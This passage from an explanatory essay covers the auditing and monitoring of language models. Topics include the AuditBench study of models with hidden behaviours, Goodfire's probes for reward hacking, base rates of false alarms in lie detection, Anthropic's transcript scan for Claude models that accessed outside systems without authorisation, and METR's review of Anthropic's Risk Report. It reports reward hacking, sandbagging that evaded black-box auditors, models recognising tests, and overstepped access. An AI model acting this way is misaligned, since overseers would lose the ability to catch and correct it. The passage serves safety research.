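The NLA also raises the same doubt as the honest persona in Split Personality Training. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so when it read an activation about chocolate, it might have produced the Oxford study from its own weights rather than from the activation. An auditor would still have learned something true about the model, but not necessarily what the target was using when it wrote the recipe.

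### Why another benchmark favoured conversation

A larger comparison gave a less favourable result. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any of them was right.

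With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts, ran them all, and gave the agent the results. One version let the target continue raw text and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another, which wrote the beginnings of the target's answers, raised it to 51.6%. The results for white-box methods were mixed, though Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the study as a case in which these methods gave an auditing agent no uplift. The table averages five white-box tools.

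| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating evasive replies | 40.2% → 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Imitating evasive replies | About 34% either way |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Evasive replies, plus a penalty for confessing | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Evasive replies, plus a penalty for confessing | Down 3.8 points |

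The white-box tools helped only with the easiest group of models, and even there the best text-based tools did better. Individual white-box tools also differed widely from the average. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because it often made the model admit to faults it didn't have. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, were one of the two most useful white-box tools. They are also the most similar of the five to NLAs, which *AuditBench* did not test.

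The tasks also differed, since the agents in *AuditBench* had to find out what a model did, while Anthropic's agent had to find out what connected the behaviours. Even in Anthropic's game, the NLA mainly helped the agent explain odd behaviours and did not significantly increase the number it found. Conversation may be the better way to find a behaviour that shows up in ordinary replies, while internal tools may be more useful for working out the reason for it.

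Part of the difference may come from the agents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent could fail to use the right evidence even when a tool provided it. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Other evidence led agents to investigate faults the model didn't have. A clear sentence is easier to act on than a list of features, and Anthropic's agent was also a more capable model than Haiku.

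The results also depend on how the target models were trained. The target in Anthropic's game had learned about its biases from documents, and in *AuditBench*, white-box tools helped only with models that had learned from documents. It's not known which kind of training best resembles the way a released model would acquire a fault. All of Sheshadri and colleagues' models had received narrow extra training, which may leave unusually clear traces in the activations.

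Text-based tools also have limits. In another 2025 auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Monitoring for reward hacking

Auditors can spend hours on a single model, but a company that monitors models in use has to check enormous numbers of transcripts. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for this kind of monitoring. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

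Its researchers found a direction associated with reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. They then looked for internet texts that activated this direction strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about an AI system that hid information in images to cheat at its task. These examples suggest that the direction represents something broader than bad code. But the texts are about cheating, so the direction may partly track the topic of a text, as Apollo's deception probe seemed to.

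Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a training run or to find and repair tasks that encourage cheating. Both uses avoid rewarding the model directly for getting past the probe.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three benchmarks. Its examples of reward hacking range from copying a remembered solution to reasoning about hidden tests. A model can reason about hidden tests without cheating, so a narrower definition would probably give lower figures.

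### False alarms when lies are rare

The hidden-goal probe's false positive rate of 3% would be too high for monitoring rare lies. Suppose a better detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags only 1% of honest answers. If $p$ is the share of answers that are lies, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.01\,(1 - p)}$$

Among 100,000 answers, this gives:

| Lies | Lies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
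|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |

Almost every alarm from such a detector would be correct at the rates of reward hacking that Goodfire reported. If lies were as rare as one in a thousand, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. In the first row of the table, the detector flags 1,094 answers, of which 95 are lies and 999 are honest. A second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would keep about 90 of the lies and only 10 of the honest answers. But independence is a strong assumption. An honest conversation about lying might set off both detectors, and both might miss a lie that leaves no trace in the activations.

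Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, so in 2026 Anthropic searched for other cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but no others as serious.

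Both stages read text, not activations. A probe with a false positive rate of 1% would have raised about 4.8 million false alarms on the same collection, so it could only have replaced the first stage. NLAs are too slow for that because they generate hundreds of tokens about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider them impractical for covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They would be more useful for examining the few transcripts left at the end.

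### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic is relying more on methods that read a model's internals as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The company's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how networks work, but it now gives more attention to monitoring current models and finding the causes of their misbehaviour.

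Evidence of this kind helps the company judge whether its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that the company doesn't know about. One of the four supporting arguments is that an alignment assessment, which combines simulated scenarios with interpretability, makes such misalignment less likely. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which is the problem NLAs had revealed in Opus 4.6.

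METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. One of the reviewers, Beth Barnes, had worked on imitative generalization with Christiano. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

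That judgment covers the whole case, and internal evidence is only part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not run their own probes or check an NLA's descriptions against the model. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms.
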